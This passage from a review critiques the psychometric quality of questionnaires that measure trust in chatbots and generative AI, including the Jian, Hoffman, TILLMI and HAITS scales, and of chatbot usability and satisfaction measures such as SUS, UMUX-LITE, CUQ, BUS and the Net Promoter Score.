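Jian and colleagues worded their scale in the 1990s, when an automated system usually did one job and did not talk. A chatbot answers in the first person, can sound sympathetic, and may help the same user with job applications, medical questions and legal problems. Its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, warn that this fluency can hide how uncertain an answer is. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, add that users can see little of the evidence behind it. According to Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, people judge such a system as both a tool and a social partner, so with each reply they consider whether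 it is accurate and whether the system is paying attention to them.

Researchers have responded with new questionnaires, but few of their items are new. Most come from older theories that treat trust as a judgement of how well a machine performs, a judgement of someone's character, or partly a feeling. A new scale is worth having only if it measures something existing scales miss, and several of the scales below have yet to do so.

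### Trust as a judgement of performance

Körber's 19-item Trust in Automation questionnaire, criticised in the HRI Scale Database for straying from its own definition, is the broadest of the machine scales. It has subscales for reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, and the respondent's general readiness to trust machines. Only two items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", ask about trust directly. The breadth helps researchers find out why trust is low, but an average of all 19 items would also rise if people simply became more familiar with similar systems.

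*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) recommends a shorter scale, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), to the US defence community, which uses automated systems to search for missing people and to take control of aircraft that are about to hit the ground. TOAST's nine items cover how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. Porter and Fealing write that until recently researchers could only infer trust from reliance, although Jian and colleagues had already written their 1998 report for the US Air Force.

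The understanding items suit a machine with a manual better than they suit a chatbot. Someone who knows how language models work may understand that they invent references, and so score high on understanding and low on performance. Averaging the two halves would put that person in the middle of the scale, with the same score as someone who has no opinion. Porter and Fealing also expect TOAST to predict when operators will misuse or disuse a system. Like any judgement of calibration, that prediction also requires a record of the system's performance.

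Hoffman and colleagues (2023) designed the Trust Scale for the AI Context by adapting eight items from older questionnaires, including the Jian scale. People rate statements such as "The outputs of the AI are very predictable" from 1 to 5. The only unfavourable statement is "I am wary of the AI". They published the scale without testing its validity. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) later tested it alongside the Jian scale with the same 1,485 people, and reported the results in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, the first version of the paper on the video study.

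A single factor fitted the answers well (CFI .986, SRMR .021), although the RMSEA of .073 was slightly above the usual cut-off. Alpha and omega were both .95. Average trust was 3.55 for the good chatbot, 1.73 for the bad one, 3.14 for the good car and 1.65 for the bad car. The Jian scale fitted worse, even after the researchers removed two items and modelled it with two factors.

Part of this advantage probably comes from the wording. A scale with only one unfavourable statement can't produce a second factor like the Jian scale's, whatever its respondents think. The single factor is therefore poor evidence that trust and distrust are the same thing. The researchers note that the scale can't measure distrust.

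Hoffman's scale also measures almost nothing that the Jian scale misses. Its scores correlated at .93 with the Jian scale's trust items, and still at about .87 after removing the differences between the four videos, as in the previous section. The good and bad chatbots were about 2.3 standard deviations apart on Hoffman's scale and 2.1 on the Jian trust items. Hoffman's scale is shorter and has a cleaner structure, which are good reasons to use it, but it is best thought of as a tidier version of the trust half of the Jian scale.

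*Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct* (Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues, 2024) instead adds dimensions. Its TrustSix questionnaire has 30 items, five each for global trust, integrity, unbiasedness, perceived performance, vigilance and transparency. An English-language sample of 883 people rated fictional systems that detected skin cancer, identified poisonous mushrooms or drove a car. A single global factor accounted for roughly 75% to 80% of the variation in total scores, alongside five narrower factors. This supports the suggestion in the previous section that a broader attitude underlies the separate trust and distrust scores, at least for systems that do one job. The researchers propose the five global items as a short form.

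### Trust as a judgement of character

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divided a colleague's trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and later researchers had to decide how much of this applied to software. McKnight and colleagues (2011) replaced the three qualities with functionality, helpfulness and reliability. They also distinguished these beliefs about a particular product from a person's general readiness to trust technology and from confidence in the safeguards around it. Lankton and colleagues (2015) measured both sets of qualities, calling the first human-like trust and the second system-like trust.

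Choung, David and Ross (2023) applied the distinction to AI. In a factor analysis of survey answers from the US public, they found two factors, human-like trust and functionality trust. Functionality trust had the larger effect on people's intention to use AI. A user with functionality trust in the phone-contract chatbot would believe that it can find a suitable contract, and a user with human-like trust would believe that it wants to find one.

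People may not separate competence, benevolence and integrity when they judge a chatbot. Lai and colleagues wrote 14 items about generative AI, grouped into competence, benevolence, integrity, social and emotional responsiveness, and transparency. When 455 Chinese adults rated them, both integrity items and two of the three benevolence items grouped with competence. The third benevolence item, on whether the tools care about the user's well-being, grouped with the items on warmth. The researchers then deleted the four items that had moved to the competence group.

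Deleting them made the factors cleaner but left the finished scale with no statement about honesty, a serious gap for software that states falsehoods fluently. The respondents may have had a good reason for not separating competence from honesty, since a chatbot that gives wrong answers is hard to tell apart from one that misleads. A single factor for both qualities could have reflected that.

Yankouskaya and colleagues keep truthfulness and ask about trustworthiness directly. They argue that existing instruments measure how willing people are to rely on a system and seldom measure what qualities people think it has. Their scale, PT-LLM-8, is based on TrustLLM, a framework that draws on more than 600 studies for testing language models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Respondents rate one statement for each dimension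 from 0 to 10, thinking of their "primary LLM", the language model they use most. One statement is that it will "provide information that is factually accurate and reliable", and another is that it will "provide unbiased and fair responses". The researchers replaced machine ethics with compliance with the law because they doubted that users could judge a model's ethics.

The same doubt applies to other items. Users can check some answers for accuracy, but they can't see how a company stores their conversations, so their privacy ratings probably reflect the company's reputation or a general impression of the chatbot. In a sample of 752 people in the UK, all eight items formed a single factor with an alpha of .90, which is what a general impression would produce. The researchers recommend using the overall score, and single items for detail on one dimension. But this alpha implies that items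 correlate at about .53 on average, which is also roughly the reliability of any one item, so a change in the privacy rating alone would be weak evidence that views on privacy had changed.

The wording also conflicts with the researchers' aim of measuring perceived trustworthiness separately from trust, because every statement begins "I trust my primary LLM will". The researchers excluded people who neither used their chatbot often nor depended on it, so the sample probably contains few of the people who trust chatbots least.

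### Cognitive and affective trust

In 1995, Daniel McAllister divided trust between people at work into cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust rests on reasons, such as a colleague's competence and record. Affective trust rests on an emotional bond and a belief that the other person cares. Someone might turn to a chatbot after a bad day because it was kind last time, but still check every date it gives her. The 27-item scale in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, described in the first section, uses this division.

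In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) developed a shorter questionnaire, the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), with four items for each kind of trust. Before recruiting anyone, they had GPT-4 answer it as 160 simulated Americans of different ages, incomes and education levels, five times each. The simulated answers formed coherent factors, but this was a weak test because each prompt also told the model how much its character trusted language models, so the answers were bound to rise and fall together.

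The researchers then surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and analyzed the answers of the 521 who had used a language model. The table shortens most of the items.

| Item | Average (1–5) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feels at ease with LLMs and shares ideas freely | 2.69 | Dropped |
| Would feel dismay if the conversations suddenly stopped | 2.23 | Closeness |
| Expects a caring response to worries about wellbeing | 2.26 | Closeness |
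| "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts" | 2.32 | Closeness |
| Thinks LLMs mostly work competently, "without hallucinations" | 2.60 | Dropped |
| Can rely on LLMs not to cause extra work through carelessness | 2.46 | Reliance |
| "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" | 3.05 | Reliance |
| "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" | 2.24 | Reliance |

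The researchers dropped two items because they loaded on both factors. They named the factors closeness (affective trust) and reliance (cognitive trust). The name "reliance" is unfortunate because the word refers to behaviour elsewhere in this literature. In the confirmatory analysis, with 261 people, the two-factor model fitted very well (CFI .995, RMSEA .046).

However, the two factors correlated at .94 in the confirmatory analysis, so they share nearly 90% of their variance. The correlation had been .77 in the exploratory analysis, and the researchers had justified keeping two factors partly because it was below .85. They didn't apply that limit to the confirmatory result or publish the fit of a one-factor model. Two of the three indices they had used to choose the number of factors also favoured a single factor.

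De Duro and colleagues defend the distinction by noting that the two scores relate differently to other measures. Reliance correlated with cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt one's thinking to new circumstances, and closeness did not, but the correlation was only .07. The two scores had almost the same weak relationships with extraversion (.16 each) and signs of depression (−.12 each). The data don't show that people's affective trust in language models differs from their cognitive trust, though six items may be too few to detect a difference.

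Some items are also doubtful measures of trust. A person may spend a long time on prompts because she doesn't trust the model to understand a simple one. Insisting on having the last word is a form of caution, yet a high rating on that item raises the trust score. The researchers suspect many respondents reacted only to the item's opening words. The scale also no longer includes its one statement on hallucinations, the false but plausible output that gave researchers a reason to write new scales.

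The 479 people who had never used a language model scored 7.4 on average, close to the minimum of 6, while users scored 14.6. Some of this gap has nothing to do with trust, because people who have never written a prompt can't score high on an item about time spent improving prompts. Users may also trust the models more, which is how De Duro and colleagues interpret the gap.

### Broader scales for generative AI

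Sun and colleagues combined all of these traditions in the Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS). They took 63 items from six questionnaires, including the Jian scale and one on trust between people who know each other. They added nine items on topics the existing ones didn't cover, drawn from interviews with 12 people and two focus groups. An exploratory analysis of 1,546 people's answers, about half from China and half from the United States, reduced the 72 items to 22 on four factors. A confirmatory analysis of another 1,426 people's answers showed an acceptable fit (CFI .956, RMSEA .055).

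| Factor | Items | Sample item | Alpha | Correlation with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend" | .94 | .27 |
| Competence trust | 6 | "I think that AI performs its role very well" | .86 | .60 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | "AI would not knowingly do anything to hurt the organization I am part of" | .81 | .46 |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive" | .89 | |

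The paper also gives omega values above .95 for the last three factors. These are too high, because the published loadings imply values close to the alphas.

Some of the items do not match the names of their factors. Four of the five perceived-risk items are distrust items from the Jian scale, and only "It is risky to interact with AI" mentions risk. The affective items describe attachment as much as trust. They include regarding the AI as a close friend and as part of oneself, but a person could be confident that a chatbot will respond kindly without seeing it in either way. One benevolence item is about whether the AI would refrain from criticising the user in front of other people, a situation few chatbot users have been in. The item makes sense for a friend, and its wording still refers to the AI as "he/she".

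The last column of the table helps answer a question from the previous section, whether the distrust items in the Jian scale mainly measure judgements of character. If they did, they should correlate most strongly with benevolence and integrity. They correlate more strongly with competence, which suggests that people who call a chatbot deceptive largely mean that it gets things wrong, though this is only a hint because the benevolence items are peculiar. The correlations are all positive in the paper, presumably because the researchers reversed the risk ratings first.

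Sun and colleagues also used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into types by the pattern of their scores, and found six types. The largest, at 54%, had high trust of every kind and saw little risk. The smallest, at 3.7%, combined high trust with high perceived risk, like the imaginary user C in the previous section. Another 7.4% resembled user A, with little trust and little distrust. Going by these figures, a single combined score would probably misdescribe only about one user in nine. The true share of people like user C may be lower than 3.7%, because someone who agrees with every statement would also end up in that group.

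Lai and colleagues built a shorter scale for China. They began with the 14 items described above, tried them on 127 people, and interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school to see what trust in AI meant to them. The main survey had 934 usable respondents. The researchers explored the answers of the first 455 and tested the resulting structure on the other 479. Ten items remained, on three factors:

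- Instrumental trust has three items, such as "Generative AI tools have powerful capabilities".
- Relational trust has four, such as "Generative AI tools can show care and warmth toward me".
- Transparency-grounded trust has three, which concern explanations and sources.

The three-factor model fitted much better than a single factor (CFI .967 against .767, RMSEA .071 against .179).

In the interviews, trust depended heavily on the task. One participant had few worries about accuracy in fictional stories but was far more sceptical of AI-generated news. Another distrusted generative AI altogether because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission. The researchers treated the task, privacy, copyright and accountability as circumstances surrounding trust and left them out of the Chinese scale, whereas PT-LLM-8 includes privacy and accountability. Two people who agree on a chatbot's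 competence but have different opinions of the company behind it would therefore tend to get different scores on PT-LLM-8 but the same score on the Chinese scale.

#### Items that ask what would increase trust

The three transparency items are phrased as conditionals, unlike the rest of the Chinese scale. Each begins "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could", and the three endings are about explaining how the tools work, explaining their outputs, and providing sources. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and more agreement gives a higher trust score.

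Someone may agree because she distrusts chatbots for not giving sources, or because she already trusts them and would welcome sources as an extra. Disagreement is equally ambiguous. It could come from someone who trusts chatbots completely, someone whose chatbot already gives sources, or someone no explanation would persuade.

The ambiguity also affects the overall trust score, which Lai and colleagues suggest calculating, when researchers need one, as the average of the three subscale scores. Suppose one user scores 4 on instrumental trust and 4 on relational trust, but 2 on transparency because her chatbot already cites its sources and she sees little room for improvement. A second user scores 3 on instrumental trust and 2 on relational trust, but badly wants explanations and so scores 5 on transparency. Both get an overall score of 3.33, although the first user trusts chatbots more.

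Lai and colleagues chose this wording deliberately. In the interviews, people described checking AI answers against other sources, looking for identifiable evidence, or wanting a human to review the answers. Lai and colleagues concluded that explanations and sources matter because they help people decide whether confidence is justified. They therefore tied the items explicitly to such evidence, to measure how far people's trust depends on it. That is worth measuring, but it is different from the amount of trust, which is all that belongs in an overall trust score.

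The survey data fit this distinction. People who used AI more often and for more purposes had higher overall scores. But when the researchers put the three subscales into the same regression, higher transparency scores went with less frequent and less varied use. Among people who find chatbots equally capable and equally warm, those who agree more strongly that explanations would increase their trust tend to use chatbots less, as one would expect if agreement partly expresses doubt.

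The transparency items most likely measure a wish for evidence, which both trusting and distrustful people can have. People with higher transparency scores also rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, which would fit if the wish comes from knowing what chatbots get wrong. The items can't measure only doubt, because transparency scores rose with instrumental and relational trust, and doubt alone would make them fall. A habit of agreeing could explain some of that rise, since all ten statements count agreement as trust. Regression can also reverse the sign of a relationship when the predictors overlap as much as these do.

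The shared opening may also have helped to create the transparency factor, because statements that begin with the same ten words tend to get similar answers. Unfavourable wording may have produced the second factor in the Jian scale in a similar way. The published alphas imply an average correlation of about .69 among the three transparency items and .47 among the three instrumental ones. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer the conditional items differently from the direct ones, and recommend testing other wordings.

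In an experiment, the conditional items could even produce the wrong result. If a designer adds reliable sources to a chatbot and users come to trust it more, some will now disagree that they would trust it more if it could provide sources, because it already does. Their transparency score falls, and the overall score may fall with it. A direct statement avoids this problem. For example, PT-LLM-8 has an item on whether the chatbot will "provide clear explanations about how their responses are generated", and its rating should rise when the explanations improve. Researchers who use the Chinese scale can report the transparency score separately and leave it out of the total.

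### The scales side by side

PT-LLM-8, TILLMI, HAITS and the Chinese scale were all developed from surveys about chatbots people already knew or about generative AI in general. None of these studies compared ratings of a chatbot that worked well with ratings of one that did not. Of the newer scales, only Hoffman's has been shown to distinguish between such chatbots, and the chatbots compared differed enormously.

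| Scale | Items | Factors or subscales | What people rate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Körber's questionnaire | 19 | Six subscales, one of them for trust itself | An automated system | Expert review, which found a mismatch with its definition of trust |
| TOAST | 9 | Understanding, performance | An automated system | Developers' validation, with defence uses in mind |
| Trust Scale for the AI Context | 8 | One | A particular AI system | Videos of good and bad systems, 1,485 people |
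| TrustSix | 30 | Global trust and five narrower factors | Fictional single-purpose systems | Written scenarios, 883 people |
| PT-LLM-8 | 8 | One | The respondent's main chatbot | Survey of 752 regular users in the UK |
| TILLMI | 6 | Closeness, reliance (correlated at .94) | Language models in general | Survey of 521 users in the US |
| HAITS | 22 | Affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, perceived risk | Generative AI in general | Two surveys in China and the US, 2,972 people |
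| Chinese scale | 10 | Instrumental, relational, transparency-grounded | Generative AI in general | Interviews and a survey of 934 people in China |

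## User satisfaction and chatbot usability

A user can trust a chatbot without being satisfied with it. Someone choosing a phone contract may believe the chatbot's advice but resent the ten minutes it took, or may enjoy the chat but distrust the price it gave and check it on the company's website. Researchers therefore measure satisfaction separately from trust, usually with questionnaires originally written for websites and office software.

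### What the user is satisfied with

ISO 9241-11 defines satisfaction as the extent to which a person's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using something meet their needs and expectations. *The Chatbot Usability Scale* (Borsci, Malizia and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with the marketing definition, in which satisfaction is a customer's emotional evaluation of a service and is closely tied to loyalty. For example, a customer may be satisfied with a chatbot that clearly and politely explains that she can't cancel her contract for another year, but still be furious with the company.

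The same standard defines usability more broadly than satisfaction, as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular people can reach particular goals with a system. Researchers can measure effectiveness by recording how many tasks people complete, and efficiency by recording how long they take. Perceived usability is the user's own opinion of how easy to use and how capable the system is. Many papers treat perceived usability and satisfaction as the same thing, but someone can find a chatbot effortless to use and still be dissatisfied because its answers were useless.

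Satisfaction also depends on what the user is judging. A thumbs-up records satisfaction with one answer, a rating at the end of a session covers a conversation, and a question about ChatGPT in general covers a product the person may have used for years. These judgements can differ. A user may find every answer in a chat good but the conversation tiresome, because she had to ask six times to get everything she needed. One bad conversation may barely change her opinion of a product that has helped her all year.

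### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke developed the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986. Respondents rate its ten statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. To score the questionnaire, researchers subtract 1 from each odd-numbered rating and subtract each even-numbered rating from 5, so each item earns 0 to 4 points. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

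The table shortens the statements and shows how the woman with the phone contract might answer.

| No. | Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use the system often | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Would need a technical person's help | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Functions work well together | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
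| 7 | Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | Had to learn a lot before starting | 1 | 4 |

Her 31 points give a score of 77.5. Researchers usually compare this score, which is not a percentage, with the average for other systems, about 68.

Six of the statements (2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 10) are about how easy the system is to use or learn. Her answers to these scored 22 of a possible 24 points, which make up 55 of her final 77.5. Most people already know how to type a message, so a chatbot can get most of these points even if its answers are poor.

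### UMUX-LITE

UMUX-LITE is a two-item questionnaire that Lewis, Utesch and Maher published in 2013 for studies where the SUS would take too long. People rate, usually from 1 to 7, how much they agree that the system's capabilities meet their requirements and that the system is easy to use. The researcher adds the two ratings, subtracts 2, divides by 12 and multiplies by 100 to get a score from 0 to 100.

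If the woman gives 4 for requirements and 7 for ease, her score is 9 / 12 × 100, or 75. The requirements item makes usefulness half of the score, unlike in the SUS. But averaging hides the difference between the two ratings. A chatbot that is very easy to use but useless (7 for ease, 1 for requirements) scores 50, and so does one that is capable but very awkward (1 for ease, 7 for requirements). Researchers can avoid this by publishing both ratings.

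### What these scales miss in conversation

A chatbot can score highly on the SUS even when users find many problems with it. In *Usability testing of a healthcare chatbot*, Holmes, Moorhead and colleagues asked 30 healthy adults to complete tasks with WeightMentor, a chatbot that helps people keep weight off, and then fill in three questionnaires. The average SUS score was 84.8, which one common grading scheme labels "Best Imaginable", but the same participants identified 53 usability issues. The researchers also point out that the SUS benchmark of 68 comes from conventional systems such as websites, not chatbots.

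The participants learned to use WeightMentor very quickly. When they repeated a task four times, only the second attempt was significantly faster than the one before. On a second, similar task, no attempt was significantly faster than the one before. A scale that gives heavy weight to ease of learning will tend to rate most chatbots highly, so it will do little to distinguish good ones from mediocre ones.

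The SUS has no item on any of the three principles of conversation design that Holmes and colleagues cite: suiting the other person's level of understanding, keeping exchanges short and repairing misunderstandings. If a chatbot repeatedly misreads a request, the user may rate it as cumbersome, which will lower the score without showing the designer why. The requirements item in UMUX-LITE has the same limitation, because one rating covers whether the chatbot understood the question, whether it answered correctly and whether it left anything out.

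### The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire

Researchers at Ulster University in Northern Ireland wrote the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) to fill this gap. It has 16 statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 5, and pairs each favourable statement with an unfavourable one. The table lists shortened versions of the statements with the ratings from the worked example in the official guide, Ulster University's *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire*.

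| Topic | Favourable (odd) | Rating | Unfavourable (even) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 1. Realistic and engaging | 4 | 2. Too robotic | 4 |
| Manner | 3. Welcoming at the start | 5 | 4. Very unfriendly | 1 |
| Purpose | 5. Explained what it was for | 4 | 6. Gave no sign of its purpose | 4 |
| Navigation | 7. Easy to navigate | 5 | 8. Easy to get confused | 1 |
| Understanding | 9. Understood the user | 4 | 10. Failed to recognise many inputs | 1 |
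| Answers | 11. Useful and informative | 4 | 12. Irrelevant | 1 |
| Errors | 13. Coped well | 3 | 14. Seemed unable to cope | 2 |
| Ease | 15. Very easy to use | 5 | 16. Very complex | 1 |

The favourable ratings add up to 34 and the unfavourable ones to 15. The researcher subtracts 8 from the first total, giving 26, and subtracts the second from 40, giving 25. The sum is 51 out of a possible 64, which converts to 79.7 out of 100.

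This imaginary respondent agrees both that the chatbot explained its purpose well and that it gave no sign of its purpose. A real person who answered this way would probably have overlooked the reverse wording of item 6, a problem described in the first section. If they had answered 2 instead of 4 on that item, their score would be 82.8.

Researchers should use the guide's calculation, not the formula in the paper by Holmes and colleagues, which has constants of 5 and 25 instead of 8 and 40 and gives even perfect answers a score below 100. The paper reports scores from 48.4 to 100, so the error is evidently only in the printed formula.

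The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) covers more of what matters in a conversation than the System Usability Scale (SUS), including understanding, errors and relevance. Its personality items are debatable, though, because they give higher scores to chatbots that seem human. A plain-spoken banking assistant would score lower even if its customers wanted nothing more.

In the WeightMentor study, the average CUQ score was 76.2, almost nine points below the average SUS score the same people gave after the same session. Ulster University describes the CUQ as comparable to the SUS, but this can only mean that both run from 0 to 100. SUS scores and scores on the User Experience Questionnaire, which uses pairs of opposite adjectives, together explained 80% of the variation in CUQ scores. The researchers suggest that the other 20% may reflect qualities specific to chatbots. It may also be random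 error, because a questionnaire with a reliability of .80 would leave 20% unexplained even if it measured nothing new.

The evidence for the CUQ's validity comes from a small study in which 26 people rated three chatbots twice, about two weeks apart, completing 156 questionnaires. An expert panel had classed the chatbots as good, average and poor. The scores differed significantly between the three chatbots, and each person's two ratings of the same chatbot correlated at more than .7. A factor analysis found four factors: personality, user experience, error handling and the introduction the chatbot gives new users.

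The correlation over two weeks is useful because few chatbot questionnaires have such evidence. The other results are weaker. With only one chatbot at each level of quality, the study can't show whether the CUQ would rank other chatbots correctly, and a single question about overall quality might have put these three in the same order. The factor analysis used six questionnaires from each person, which is much less informative than questionnaires from 156 different people.

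### The Bot Usability Scale

Borsci and colleagues developed the Bot Usability Scale (BUS) for customer service chatbots. They started with 38 qualities of a good chatbot from an earlier review and revised the list using 34 publications. Then 29 designers and users rated how important each quality was, and 16 people discussed the revised list in focus groups. Fourteen qualities remained, and the team wrote 42 items, three for each quality.

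The focus groups rejected some qualities that other questionnaires measure. Only half of the participants thought personality mattered, although the CUQ's first item is about it. Fifteen of the 16 considered "ease of use" too vague, although it makes up half of UMUX-LITE. Participants also tended to confuse trustworthiness with credibility, and said they would decide whether to trust a chatbot based on the credibility of its answers. The participants were mostly young people thinking about short exchanges with companies, and the developers suggest that personality and enjoyment may matter more in long-term use.

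#### From 42 items to 11

To shorten the scale, the team asked 96 volunteers to each try five chatbots from a set of ten. An exploratory factor analysis of 385 questionnaires produced five factors. The team then removed items until every multi-item factor was reliable enough, which left 15 items with an overall alpha of .87.

*A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale* (Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues, 2022) then tested the scale's 15 items on 209 people, who completed 1,292 questionnaires about 26 chatbots in English, German, Dutch or Spanish. The team removed the four items with the weakest loadings, and the resulting BUS-11 had an alpha of .89.

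| Factor | What the items cover |
|---|---|
| Accessibility | Whether the user could easily find the chatbot and detect its function |
| Quality of functions | Clear communication, keeping track of context, understandable responses |
| Quality of conversation and information | Understanding the user's goal, the right amount of information, no unnecessary information, accuracy |
| Privacy and security | Whether the chatbot tells users about privacy issues |
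| Response time | Whether the wait for an answer was short |

A nine-item version without the privacy and response-time items fitted the data better (CFI .970 against .945) and was just as reliable. The researchers still recommended 11 items, because people in the earlier interviews and focus groups had cared about privacy and speed. This was sensible, because improving the fit by removing topics that matter to users would have made the scale less complete.

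All 11 statements are favourable, so respondents can't misread a negatively worded item, but anyone who agrees with everything gives the chatbot a high score. Researchers also need to check which end of the answer scale means agreement. The 2022 paper lists the 15-item version with 5 as "strongly agree" and the 11-item version with 5 as "strongly disagree". Someone who used the second layout without reversing the scores would rank the best chatbots last.

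#### How much the BUS adds to UMUX-LITE

BUS-11 scores agree closely with UMUX-LITE scores. In the 2022 study, the Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) between them was .68. Ignoring ties, this means the two scales put two randomly chosen ratings in the same order about 84% of the time. In normally distributed data, a tau of .68 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about .88. Neither scale is perfectly reliable, so even if both measured exactly the same thing, their scores would hardly correlate more strongly.

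The overall BUS score is therefore nearly interchangeable with the UMUX-LITE score, which averages the answers to two simple questions. Average scores for the ten chatbots in the 2021 study ranged more widely on UMUX-LITE (47% to 88%) than on the BUS (52% to 80%), although a two-item score also tends to vary more from person to person.

The BUS subscales are more useful than the total score. In the 2021 study, scores for accessibility, privacy and response time were only weakly related to UMUX-LITE for several of the chatbots, and not significantly related for some. A designer who learns that people are unhappy with the privacy information knows what to fix, so researchers who use the BUS have good reason to report its subscales as well as the total.

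#### Five, four or three factors

Researchers have since translated the BUS-11 into several languages and tested it again, with different conclusions about its structure.

| Version | Questionnaires | People | Alpha | Agreement with UMUX-LITE | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Dutch and Spanish | 1,292 | 209 | .89 | tau .68 | Five |
| Italian | 1,359 | 340 | .92 | tau .67 | Five |
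| Turkish | 557 | 199 | .92 | tau .69 | Five |
| Russian | 207 | 207 | .81 | correlation .85 | Three, from nine items |
| Chinese | 438 | 214 | .92 | Not tested | Three, from nine items |

Much of the disagreement over the number of factors in the BUS-11 comes from how researchers treat privacy and response time, which have only one item each. A factor can't be identified from a single item. The five-factor model includes both as factors, while the three-factor models leave them out. The other nine items fall into the same three groups in every version.

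The Russian and Chinese results are weak evidence that people in these countries think about chatbots differently. Rafikova and Voronin (2025), in *Evaluating Chatbot usability*, surveyed 207 Russian speakers, most of them ChatGPT users. They found that the five-factor model fitted very badly and suggested that privacy matters less to Russian users than to other Europeans. But the published test has 66 degrees of freedom, which is what an 11-item model has when it estimates nothing from the data. The usual five-factor model would have 36. The test probably went wrong, so we can learn little from it about the model or about Russian attitudes to privacy.

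Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, removed the privacy and response-time items before running their factor analysis. They suggest that Chinese users may distinguish fewer aspects of usability, but their analysis could not have found separate factors for the items they had removed. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. An alpha of .93 for the four information items implies an average correlation of about .77 between them, but the published loadings imply .45 at most.

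More importantly, the two quality factors may not be separate. *Unleashing the potential of Turkish chatbots* (Aktaş, Şişman and Borsci, 2025) reports a correlation of .94 between them in the Turkish version, and they also correlated strongly in the Italian version. People who thought a chatbot communicated clearly almost always thought its information was good. Merging the two factors would leave access, quality, privacy and speed to report. That is probably the most practical way to use the scale, though researchers would need to compare the merged model with the original.

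A good model fit doesn't show that people answered carefully. Aktaş and colleagues asked participants to say goodbye to each chatbot and later tested whether they remembered its reply. In 315 of the 557 cases, participants answered wrongly or not at all. The five-factor model fitted the questionnaires from these cases almost as well as the others (CFI .997 against .999). People may be able to rate a chat properly without remembering how it ended, or a vague overall impression may be enough to produce the expected pattern.

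### Single ratings and the recommendation question

Many companies and researchers ask a single question instead of using a scale. One answer is less reliable than an average of several, as the first section explained, but single questions are useful for measuring satisfaction at a precise moment. Holmes and colleagues asked WeightMentor users to rate from 1 to 7 how easy they thought each task would be and, afterwards, how easy it had been. Comparing the two ratings shows whether the chatbot met the user's expectations, which are part of the ISO definition but which most satisfaction questionnaires don't measure.

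The best-known single question about a whole product is how likely a person is, on a scale from 0 to 10, to recommend it to a friend or colleague. Fred Reichheld introduced it in 2003 as a measure of customer loyalty. People who answer 9 or 10 are called promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 passives, and those who answer 6 or below detractors. The Net Promoter Score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it runs from −100 to 100.

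The Net Promoter Score discards a lot of information. If ten people all give a chatbot 8, its score is 0. The score is also 0 if five people give it 10 and five give it 0, although half of its users then strongly dislike it. The score is also imprecise in small studies. With 100 respondents, of whom 40 are promoters and 20 are detractors, the score is 20, with a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction.

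Asking users whether they would recommend a chatbot works poorly for some chatbots. Few people would recommend their bank's help chatbot to a friend, however well it worked, because only the bank's customers can use it. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night may value it highly but not want friends to know. Others may recommend a chatbot because it's free or entertaining. Treating the answer as a measure of satisfaction confuses satisfaction with loyalty, which the question was meant to predict.

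Researchers sometimes use SUS scores to class respondents as promoters or detractors. In one scheme, promoters are those who give a score above 78.8 and detractors are those who give a score below 62.7. WeightMentor's average of 84.8 is in the promoter range, although the published results include no question about whether participants would recommend it.

### Whether a satisfied user has been well served

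Users can only rate the parts of a chatbot's service that they can see. A customer who gets a phone contract through a chatbot knows at once whether the chatbot was polite and quick, but she may not find out for months whether the contract suits her. The accuracy item in the BUS has the same limit, because it records whether the answers felt accurate. The BUS studies compared users' BUS ratings with their ratings on other questionnaires. Participants in the 2022 study were told that they could evaluate a chatbot whether or not they had completed the task.

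In the Turkish study, participants said in 55 cases that they had failed to get what they needed from the chatbot but could still judge it. Average satisfaction in these cases was 68.6%, compared with 77.8% in the others. The paper describes this difference as not statistically significant, but the published averages, spreads and group sizes imply that it is about four times its standard error. Participants were less satisfied when they didn't get what they needed, but not by much. If the percentages are shares of the maximum rating of 5, as the paper suggests, 68.6% is an average rating of 3.43, which is still above neutral.

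#### Four weeks with ChatGPT

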